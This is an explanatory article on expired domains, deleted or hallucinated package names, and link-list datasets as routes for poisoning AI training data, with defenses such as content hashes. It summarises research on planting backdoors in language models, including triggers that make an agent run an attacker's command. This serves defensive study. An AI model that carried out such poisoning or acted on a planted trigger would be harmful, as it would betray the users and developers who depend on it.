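# Stale and Invented References as a Security Risk for AI: Expired Domains, Hallucinated Packages and Dead Links

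## What stale references are and how strangers can claim them

A reference is a name or address that points to something stored elsewhere, such as a web address in a dataset or a package name in a program's list of requirements. Much of AI depends on references. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and each person who trains on one downloads the images again from those addresses. Agents, which are language models connected to tools for fetching pages, running commands and installing software, constantly follow references, often without a person checking them first.

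A stale reference points to something that has expired or that its owner has abandoned, deleted or renamed. A hallucinated reference comes from a language model and points to something that does not exist. Following either kind usually produces only an error message. The reference becomes a security risk when the name is also unowned, meaning that nobody holds it and the service that assigns such names would give it to a newcomer. Whoever registers the name then controls what everyone who uses the reference receives.

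### How a name turns into content

To fetch a page from a domain name such as example.com, a browser or crawler first asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory, for the numerical address of the server, then requests the page from that server. A registry records who holds each name under a given ending, such as .com or .uk, and sells names through intermediaries called registrars. The DNS lookup returns whatever address the current holder has entered, with no information about earlier holders. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) notes that no standard mechanism warns a client when a domain it has contacted before now belongs to someone else. Encryption does not protect against this change, because anyone who can show control of the domain today can get the certificate needed for the browser's padlock and read the traffic just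 as the old holder did.

Packages, or bundles of reusable code, work much the same way. Python programmers publish theirs on the Python Package Index (PyPI) and JavaScript programmers on npm. Both are registries too, since they tie each package name to an account. An install command sends the name to the registry, gets back a list of versions and files, and downloads the newest version by default. In *Revival Hijack* (2024), the software security company JFrog tested what happens when the account behind a name changes. JFrog published a harmless package on PyPI, deleted it, and published a different one under the same name from a second account. The standard Python installer listed the second package as an ordinary update to the first and installed it without a warning.

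On a code host such as GitHub, a repository's address combines an account name with a repository name, and the host looks up the account first. In all of these systems, users trust a name because of what it used to point to or because it sounds right, but the registry records only who holds it now.

### Lapsed, departed and imaginary owners

The simplest case is a domain whose owner stops paying for it. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes a web analytics service that closed in 2014. Shops that had embedded its script never removed it. Years later, criminals registered the expired domain and used it to serve code that copied credit card numbers, and more than 40 online shops passed that code on to their customers. When the same thing happens to addresses in a dataset, later downloaders receive different data from earlier ones, and split-view poisoning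 relies on this difference.

An owner can also move or leave while others still use the old address. According to GitHub's documentation page *Username changes*, anyone may claim an account name after its holder switches to another. GitHub redirects the old repository addresses, but a redirect stops working if the new holder of the name creates a repository with the same name as the old one. Among the accounts behind published tools for agents, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 304 that had been renamed and whose old names a stranger could claim.

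A hallucinated name never had an owner. Suppose a programmer asks a model for code that reads an obscure file format. The model may write a program that imports a package whose name fits the purpose but which nobody has ever published. If an attacker registers that name, a practice called slopsquatting, the program's next user installs the attacker's code.

Typosquatting and dependency confusion are older attacks that resemble the claiming of stale references but work differently. Typosquatting means registering a name close to a popular one and waiting for people to mistype it. PyPI partly prevents this by refusing new names that differ from existing ones only in punctuation or in look-alike characters such as the letter l and the digit 1, as JFrog describes. The rule does nothing for a deleted package, whose name the victim spells correctly, and little for an invented name that resembles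 no existing one. Dependency confusion exploits names that already have an owner in another registry. A company uses a package internally under a private name, an attacker registers the same name on a public registry, and an installer set up to search both places picks the public copy. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the method widely known in 2021 by running his own test code inside more than 35 large companies.

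### Four conditions for harm

A stale or hallucinated reference does damage only if four things hold at once:

1. Something still uses the reference.
2. Nobody holds the name.
3. The registry lets a newcomer take it.
4. The user, or the user's software, accepts the content without checking its origin.

Every defense works by removing at least one of these four conditions. All four were present in an incident that JFrog reconstructed. In March 2024, a developer deleted their Python package for a website-monitoring service. A stranger took the name almost immediately and published the original code unchanged. About two weeks later, the same stranger released an update containing malicious code. Anyone inspecting the package on the day of the takeover would have found nothing wrong with its contents, since only the owner had changed.

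It is easy to underestimate how often stale references are still used. After finding that strangers could take over deleted PyPI names, JFrog registered the most downloaded ones itself and filled them with empty packages. These placeholders were downloaded almost 200,000 times in three months, although the originals had been gone for months or years. Roughly nine in ten of those downloads were of a single package that a plugin for a popular code editor still recommended. The total is therefore a poor guide to the typical deleted package, but it shows how much demand one automated recommendation can sustain for a package that no longer exists. JFrog could not confirm how many of the downloads would have led to running code. Registering the names also prevented anyone else from claiming them.

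Registries differ on the third condition. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, compared 13 package registries and found that nine, including npm, forbid or restrict deletion by users. PyPI does not. The proposal would have barred most deletions more than 72 hours after upload, but Woodruff and Challande withdrew it in September 2025 after discussion showed that Python's formal proposal process was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy. PyPI routinely blocks the names of packages that its administrators remove as malicious, but others can claim names that owners give up themselves, as *Lock the Ghost* (2026), an analysis by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, explains. JFrog estimated that about 120,000 deleted packages were open to takeover in 2024, or 22,000 after excluding malicious ones and those with little history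 of use. GitHub takes a middle course and, according to its *Username reference*, permanently retires the addresses of heavily used repositories when their owner changes names.

The fourth condition is the one a user can break alone, usually by pinning, which means fixing a reference to one exact version or content hash instead of whatever the name returns today. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. This makes it a stronger pin than a version number. CERT.at describes how a stranger took over umap, a Python package, after its author removed it. The stranger was able to publish under the same version number as the original because PyPI's safeguard against replacement applies to individual files, not to the version as a whole. A user who had pinned only the version number could therefore get the stranger's file. A hash recorded before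 the takeover would prevent this because the stranger's file wouldn't match it.

Many projects keep a lock file, a machine-written list of the exact files they depend on and their hashes. By January 2026, the last legitimate umap file had been off the index for about two months. From then on, users downloaded it more than 1,000 times, mostly through lock files. Lock file users were safe unless they regenerated the list while the stranger held the name, because the new list could have recorded the stranger's file and its hash. A hash shows that a file is the same one as before, but a package that a model has just invented has no earlier file to compare with.

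### From registration to re-registration

Domains expire on a schedule, and other registries rely on them. A holder pays for a fixed term, usually one or more years, and must renew to keep the name. For generic endings such as .com and .org, ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, sets minimum rules for what follows a missed payment. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days after it. If the holder's contact address is at the expiring domain, reminders sent there may not arrive, so ICANN recommends a second address at a different domain.

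After a domain expires, the old holder can still renew it during a grace period of up to 45 days. If the registrar keeps the name for eight days or more after expiry, it must interrupt normal DNS service for at least the last eight days of that period, so the site stops working. Once the registrar deletes the registration, a 30-day redemption period begins. The name now leads nowhere, and only the old holder can recover it, for a fee that PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) puts at 70 to more than 200 dollars. The name then spends five days pending deletion before the registry releases it to the public. The whole process takes about 80 days. Country endings such as .uk and .de follow their own rules, which vary widely.

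A domain that expires and is then registered by a new holder has therefore usually been dead for several weeks in between, so anyone who checks links regularly has a chance to notice. Someone who checks only after the new holder has taken over sees a working link.

Companies called dropcatchers compete for the most valuable expired domain names and sometimes register them within a second of release. They look for short, memorable names and good search rankings. A domain that only software contacts has neither, so it may remain available at the ordinary price.

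### What re-registered domains receive

Over six years, *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016), an early count of this abuse, identified 27,758 domains on public blacklists that had expired before someone registered them again for malicious use. To measure how much traffic a new holder inherits, So and colleagues registered 201 expired domains in 2019, for about seven dollars each, and recorded every request to them. In four months they logged 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses.

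Much of that traffic was noise from the automated scanners that contact every machine on the internet. To filter it out, So and colleagues also ran 52 placebo servers with no domain attached and discarded any visitor that had contacted one of them. The least popular domains drew about as many visitors as the placebos. The most popular drew more than ten times as many as the busiest placebo. These included a former file-sharing tracker, a service that collected usage statistics from university computer labs, and a contact point for a common Android software library. In cases like these, the requests came from programs, which had no way to detect that the domain had changed owners. The traffic did not reliably fade over the months. By the researchers' own assessment, most of the 201 domains probably posed no great danger, and the risk was concentrated in a handful.

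A more recent and much broader study, *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), ran a system named EchoLoc for 32 days in July and August 2025. EchoLoc compared a continuous feed of registration records with older ones and flagged any domain that had an earlier creation date on file. It then searched the DNS logs of Infoblox, a company that handles lookups for large organizations, to find which flagged domains Infoblox's customers were still requesting. For those not already on Infoblox's threat lists, it captured the web page and had GPT-4o score it for signs of danger. A classifier trained on 2,000 hand-labeled sites then used these scores, along with features of the page's code and appearance, to identify malicious pages with 95% precision and 95% recall.

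| Stage of the EchoLoc study | Domains |
|---|---|
| Registrations observed | 144.6 million |
| Re-registrations of expired names | 1.5 million |
| Re-registered and requested by customers | 66,000 |
| Of these, malicious | 9,171 (13.9%) |

The last row needs careful reading because the classifier treated gambling as high-risk. Of the 3,841 malicious domains that were new to Infoblox, the language model labeled 3,039 as gambling. Most of the new holders of these domains wanted human visitors and search rankings, and were not feeding altered files to software. But the study dropped domains that showed no web page, so it could have missed a holder who answered only automated requests. It also covered only the traffic of corporate customers.

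One domain in the data is much more relevant to the concern about pipelines and agents. It had belonged to a content delivery network, a service that stores scripts and style files for other websites, and many sites had its address built into their pages. It expired in July 2025, and its new holder redirected it to a site for unauthorized downloads from a social media platform. Muzammil and colleagues counted a total of 2.25 million lookups from 1,121 organizations across the periods before and after the change. The new holder seems to have wanted only the visitors, but someone with other aims could have responded to requests for the network's scripts with their own.

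### Names that rest on domains

An expired domain can also put accounts tied to it at risk. PyPI accounts are linked to email addresses, and whoever registers an expired email domain can receive the password-reset messages sent there. This had happened to at least one PyPI project by 2022. PyPI now checks the domains daily and stops trusting an address once its domain enters the redemption period. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also need a second login factor, so the risk is mainly to old, inactive accounts.

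Maven Central, the main public repository for Java packages, derives package names from domains, so the holder of example.com publishes under com.example. It verifies the domain only once, at the start. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the registration history of the domains behind 31,853 such prefixes and found that 4,842 of them (15.2%) rested on a domain that had since lapsed or changed hands. Under 214 prefixes, new package versions appeared even after someone had registered the domain again. These may not be attacks, since the original developers may have kept publishing after giving up the domain. The researchers have not yet compared the signing keys, which would settle the question. The study probably undercounts changes of ownership, because a domain sold without expiring leaves no trace in its data. The researchers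 also examined a cryptocurrency naming service that offers two ways of linking a domain to a wallet. One checks the domain only once, and about 24% of the links made that way had outlasted the ownership behind them. The other checks at every use, which prevents such outdated links from surviving.

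## Expired domains in training data

Models that generate images or match them with descriptions learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Publishers of these collections rarely distribute the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, is a table covering more than five billion images. Each row holds an image's web address and a caption, usually taken from the page where the image appeared. To train on it, a developer runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address and saves it with the caption.

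One reason some datasets contain only links to images is size. The images behind LAION-5B total several hundred terabytes, which would be expensive to store and send. Copyright is another reason, and *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) gives it as the usual explanation. Some publishers also worry about privacy, since a copy of a photograph in a dataset keeps circulating after the person in it has had the original taken down.

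The images behind a list of links can change. The curator who compiles the list fetches the images first, and each downloader fetches them again later. Curators often filter the images, for example by dropping those that do not fit their captions, but this checks only the versions they fetched. Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the finished model behaves. In split-view poisoning, the attacker puts new images under the old captions after the curator's check. They choose the images on the domain but cannot edit the captions or add rows to the list.

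### The 2022 measurements

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could poison widely used datasets. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, but most of the measurements date from 2022. Of the ten datasets they examined, seven pair images with captions and three older ones pair photographs of celebrities with names.

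"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centers, in May and again in August 2022, all found no DNS record for it. It counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale that August. It left out names that speculators already held, because buying those is slow and expensive. The table gives the paper's results, including three datasets from 2023 added in a later version.

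| Dataset | Released | Links (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Complete downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
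| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |

The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from the slides for Carlini's talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*. The three LAION sets from 2022 together make up LAION-5B, so about 24 million of LAION-5B's links pointed to expired domains within months of the dataset's release.

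Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new lists can contain them too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released. Expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains collected to expire before the release.

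The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. The dataset has 408 million links, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Larger purchases cost more per image, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images, at half a cent each. The price per image rises because domains cost about the same to register, but a few abandoned ones had hosted a great many images and most had hosted few. These are yearly prices, which Carlini and colleagues took from Google's registrar in July 2023. A buyer has to keep paying for as long as people download the dataset.

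For each of the ten datasets, less than $60 a year was enough to buy expired domains hosting 0.01% of the images, but the number of images this represents depends on the dataset's size. In FaceScrub, which has 100,000 links, 0.01% is ten photographs. Spending $1,000 would have bought control of about 600 images in FaceScrub and more than 230,000 in LAION-2B-en, even though the percentage for FaceScrub is sixty times as high.

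Old links are only a danger if people still download from them. To test this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that had hosted many images and three picked at random, and ran a server that logged every request to them for a year, starting in August 2022. The server answered each image request with an error, so nobody's dataset changed. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To isolate dataset downloads, the researchers counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the six domains, including at least one on each domain. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for addresses in the dataset.

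In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, since they excluded downloads spread over several internet addresses. People also seldom download the billion-image lists whole. They use smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and those downloads would usually have failed the 90% test. Most of the traffic, 77%, carried the signature of a single free program, img2dataset, and many visitors requested the links in the same random order as the dataset, so they were almost certainly downloading it.

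Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain hosting more than ten images matched the pattern. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison found two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse briefly and had re-encoded the files.

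The search in LAION-400M was weaker. Nobody had kept the original files, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of the images. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. With so many harmless changes, they could have missed a small, careful attack on one of the other domains.

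### Link lists in 2026

Researchers still train models on lists of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents new captions for about 490 million images from Conceptual 12M, several LAION selections and DataComp, a newer list of captioned web images. The release contains the captions but not the images, so users must get the images from the original addresses or from someone's saved copy. LAION has also reissued LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B, which is still a list of links, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected child abuse material.

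The crawl by Oh and colleagues comes closest to a recent measurement of dead links at this scale. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million DataComp links and received a file from 76.1% of them. In 2024, *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* reported a success rate of just under 90% for its DataComp downloads. The two efforts covered different parts of the list, so the difference in success rates is only a rough indication of link decay. Most of the 2026 failures occurred because servers refused the request or no longer had the image. The domain name did not resolve for 10.9 million links, or 2.9% of those tried.

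That 2.9% is higher than the share on expired domains in any of the 2022 caption datasets, but it was measured differently. Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over three months, while a large crawl can fail to resolve a name because of a temporary fault. A name that does not resolve may also be unavailable to buy. The 2.9% also misses expired domains that a stranger has since registered, because those resolve normally. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 count of buyable domains, so the 2026 price of enough domains to control 0.01% of a popular dataset is unknown.

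Downloading habits have changed little. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs that its publishers distribute as 1.7 million links because of copyright and bandwidth. When a link fails permanently, the download program tries another until it has 100,000 images. The program checks that each file is complete, but any intact image passes this check, including one from a domain's new owner.

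Some text datasets now use the same format. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, relies on its users to download the documents again from their sources. On 3 August 2026, its developers tried this on samples of 5,000 records and could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files. Only 5% of the web page records and 8% of the PDF records produced exactly the text in the archive. The text extraction software accounts for part of the difference, because more than half of the downloaded PDFs were identical to the archived files. Anyone who compared the old and new text would still find differences in most documents, even if no attacker had changed anything.

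A few publishers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does so partly because others can change what an open web link returns. It can do this legally because its images are in the public domain, but most images on the web are not.

Cybersecurity agencies of several allied countries mention the threat of split-view poisoning in joint guidance of 22 May 2025, according to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*. As of December 2026, no one appears to have reported a confirmed case of a training dataset being poisoned through an expired domain. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in an unofficial catalog of AI security cases, classifies the 2022 work as an exercise. The absence of cases is mildly reassuring at best, since few downloaders check for changed images and the last systematic search ended in August 2022.

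### Stored crawls and Wikipedia snapshots

Language models learn mostly from text that someone has already collected and stored. The largest source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that repeatedly crawls the web and publishes the pages it saves. FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used training datasets, come entirely from Common Crawl, as do 97% of the documents in a third, Dolma 3. A stored crawl contains the page text itself, so everyone who downloads it gets the same text, even if a page's domain has since expired.

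The next crawl visits the live web again, and where a domain has changed hands it can collect the new holder's pages. Infoblox, the DNS company whose logs Muzammil and colleagues used, counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired names a day in the first half of 2026, nearly one in five of all new registrations, as TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports. Most of these buyers probably want visitors and search rankings, like those in the earlier study. No published study seems to have measured how many of their pages end up in training data.

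A web crawl is less predictable for an attacker than a published list of links. The list shows which addresses downloaders will request, and its curator has already accepted each entry. In a crawl, the crawler has to find a new page, which must then pass the filters that developers apply before training. Defenders have no trusted original to compare a crawl against. Web pages change all the time for good reasons, and Carlini and colleagues saw no general rule for telling which changes to trust.

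Unwanted text appears to reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence that state-linked propaganda has done so. However, propagandists can publish on their own sites, so they do not need expired domains.

Carlini and colleagues described a second attack, on datasets built from Wikipedia's regular snapshots. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so someone could make a harmful edit just before an article is copied, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. The researchers estimated from past edit records, without making any edits themselves, that the attack could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

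### How few images are enough

A model does not simply average over its training data, so a poisoned share of 0.01% can matter. Models handle random errors well, such as wrong captions scattered through a dataset, but poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction on one narrow point, where there may be little clean data to counteract them.

Early evidence came in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis poisoned models that score how well an image fits a piece of text. They changed about 300 images in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%. They assumed the attacker could also write the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do.

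Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning on LAION-400M by training one model on the full dataset after replacing some images in their own copy with poisoned ones. Each attack put the same picture in 1,000 rows whose captions already suited its aim. It used only rows whose original images were on domains that could be bought, within a budget of $1,000. One set of attacks tried to make the model mislabel ten chosen pictures, for example as "apple", and succeeded for six. The other set tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and succeeded for nine.

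A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the $60 purchase would have covered forty times as many, so an attacker on a small budget could have controlled enough images to affect this kind of model. However, the result rests on 20 pictures and one training run, and each attack changed only how the model treated one specific picture. Every attack also repeated the same picture 1,000 times. A developer who removed duplicate images before training would have reduced each set to a single copy, and the paper reports no test of whether one copy would still have an effect.

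Other filters are less relevant. Oh and colleagues got usable images from only 40% of the DataComp links they tried. They discarded another 35% because the images were too small, but the size filter does not depend on who supplied the image.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers long expressed the amount of poisoned text needed to attack a language model as a percentage of its training text. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of that text could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For a large model, 0.1% is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew.

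Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, as is standard. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to this text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

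The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on, not on their share of the training data. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was no less effective in the largest model, even though that model had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

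The same pattern held in two further experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned chat models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

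The figure of 250 may not apply to every attack. The main experiment tested one simple behavior that is easy to learn and measure. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack, on training sets of a few thousand examples, in which the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether any backdoor planted in this first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

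### What filters remove

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents went straight into the training data. On the real web, they would first have to get there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for one route, comments that strangers post on other people's web pages. Its method, HalfLife, follows a comment through each step between the page and the training set and multiplies the chances of surviving them:

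1. Of 181,857 pages sampled from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments came through.
3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

The product is about 0.13%, or roughly one attempted page in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, not live sites, so the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators, which would lower the rate.

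The third step removes the most, but it does not detect poison. It applies general rules about length and repetition, which 28.8% of pages passed, then a filter for English, which 40.4% of those passed, and finally a quality score, which 47.1% of the remaining pages passed. Pages with their original comments survived the step at a similar rate, 7.2%. Removing duplicate documents had no effect on the planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page.

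Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, which can remove some of the poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish triggers and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. The gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents is therefore easier to remove than a plainly worded false claim.

These numbers do not transfer directly to expired domains. The new holder of a domain controls whole pages, so the first step, checking whether a page accepts comments, does not apply. The later steps would still apply, but nobody has measured their rates for such pages. A single abandoned site can have several hundred pages, so it could supply 250 documents if the crawler visited them and enough passed the filters.

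### What later training removes

Developers first train a model on web text in a long stage called pretraining. They then train it on smaller, more carefully chosen data to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, for agents, use tools. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive this second stage, called post-training, and their results suggest different answers.

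Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a sentence favoring the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean text, 63.7% when the passages made up 0.001% of the text, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. The 0.001% dose is about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues.

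Post-training on clean conversations removed most of this effect. In the largest model, a shift of 11 to 19 percentage points shrank to 2 or 3. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the passages had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model kept none of the effect.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when it met a trigger. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the attacker's command.

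The attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest when the trigger occurred naturally in users' requests. The rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also scored as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who tested only capability would not have noticed the poisoning.

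The 92.7% result came from a large dose, 0.1% of the text in this study. That is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of tasks with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. At these doses, results from single training runs are too noisy to show a trend, but they do show that a trace of the backdoor can survive.

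| Study | Models | Poison | Effect of the poison | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One image-text model | 1,000 images per target | Wrong label for 6 of 10 pictures, false safety flag for 9 of 10 | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger, at every size | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% to 0.1% of text | Preference shifted by 11 to 19 points in the largest model | 2 to 3 points left |
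| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 0.1% of text | Weak until the model learned to act as an agent | Attacker's command on 10.5% or 92.7% of tasks in the largest model, depending on the trigger |

In one of the two 2026 studies, larger models lost more of the poisoned behavior during post-training, while in the other they kept more. This may be because the studies planted different kinds of behavior. A general preference for one company over another shows up in ordinary conversation, where clean training can weaken it. Clean training doesn't correct a response to a specific trigger if the trigger never appears in the data. Neither study tested this explanation, and all of the models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

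The evidence that someone holding an expired domain could poison a model is strongest for image-text models, where 1,000 images were enough and the domains were cheap. For language models, a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a raw model, but a reliable attack on a finished agent has so far taken hundreds of thousands. No published experiment has traced poisoned data from a re-registered domain, through a real crawl and its filters, to the behavior of a finished model.

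## Protecting training pipelines from changed links

The people who compile link lists do not control the domains on them and cannot stop strangers from registering the ones that expire. Most defenses therefore apply during download, either by rejecting files that have changed or by making the links unnecessary. Others involve checking the data for poisoned examples afterward.

### Checking content hashes

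The most direct defense is to publish a content hash with every link. Carlini and colleagues describe the check in three steps:

1. When the curator first fetches an image, they compute a hash from the raw file and store it in the same row as the link and caption.
2. A later downloader fetches whatever the link now returns and computes a hash from that file in the same way.
3. If the two hashes differ, the downloader discards the file.

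This removes one of the four conditions for harm, which is that users accept content without checking it. A stranger can still buy the domain, but downloaders will reject anything the new owner puts there except an exact copy of the old image.

The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Websites resize, crop and recompress images or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online.

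Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless, since a search of the larger domains in CC-3M found only one whose new owner was returning different images. If an attacker had spent $1,000 on expired domains, they could have controlled at least 0.08% of the list, or about 2,600 images. The check would have caught every poisoned image, but it would have discarded about 680 harmless images for each one. If the attacker had controlled only 0.01% of the list, it would have discarded roughly 5,500 for each one. These figures cover five years of changes, so someone who downloads a new list within months of its release would presumably lose fewer harmless images.

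Some of the files that a hash check rejects would be useless for training anyway, such as the error pages saved as images that the download program in *Theia* had to guard against.

How many documents pass a hash check depends on whether the curator hashes the file or the text extracted from it. In *RefinedGAW*'s download test, 23% of the PDF records returned a file identical to the archived one, almost three times the share whose extracted text matched exactly. For web pages, a strict check on the text would have left very little to train on.

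A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the curator computed the hash, so a file that was already poisoned then will pass. This is a particular risk when a list takes a long time to compile. Some of COYO-700M's images were already on expired domains the day it was released. If its curators had computed hashes by downloading everything again that day, they could have recorded files from a domain's new owner as the originals.

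Downloaders also have to trust the list itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of links, captions and hashes, like those that exist for website certificates. The log would make it harder for someone who had broken into a maintainer's systems to secretly give different people different lists.

### Which datasets have hashes and who checks them

When Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets in their study, only the two smallest, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. One version of LAION-5B included hashes, but its makers had computed them from the web address and caption, which stay the same when the image changes. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets have since added image hashes.

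CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images, has included hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the list, labels the hash column "Safeguard for data poisoning". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that users still have to fetch every image from the web with a download program.

| Dataset | Image fingerprints supplied with the list |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes, before the 2023 study |
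| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes, added after the researchers' warning |
| DataComp CommonPool | SHA-256 hashes, from its release in 2023 |
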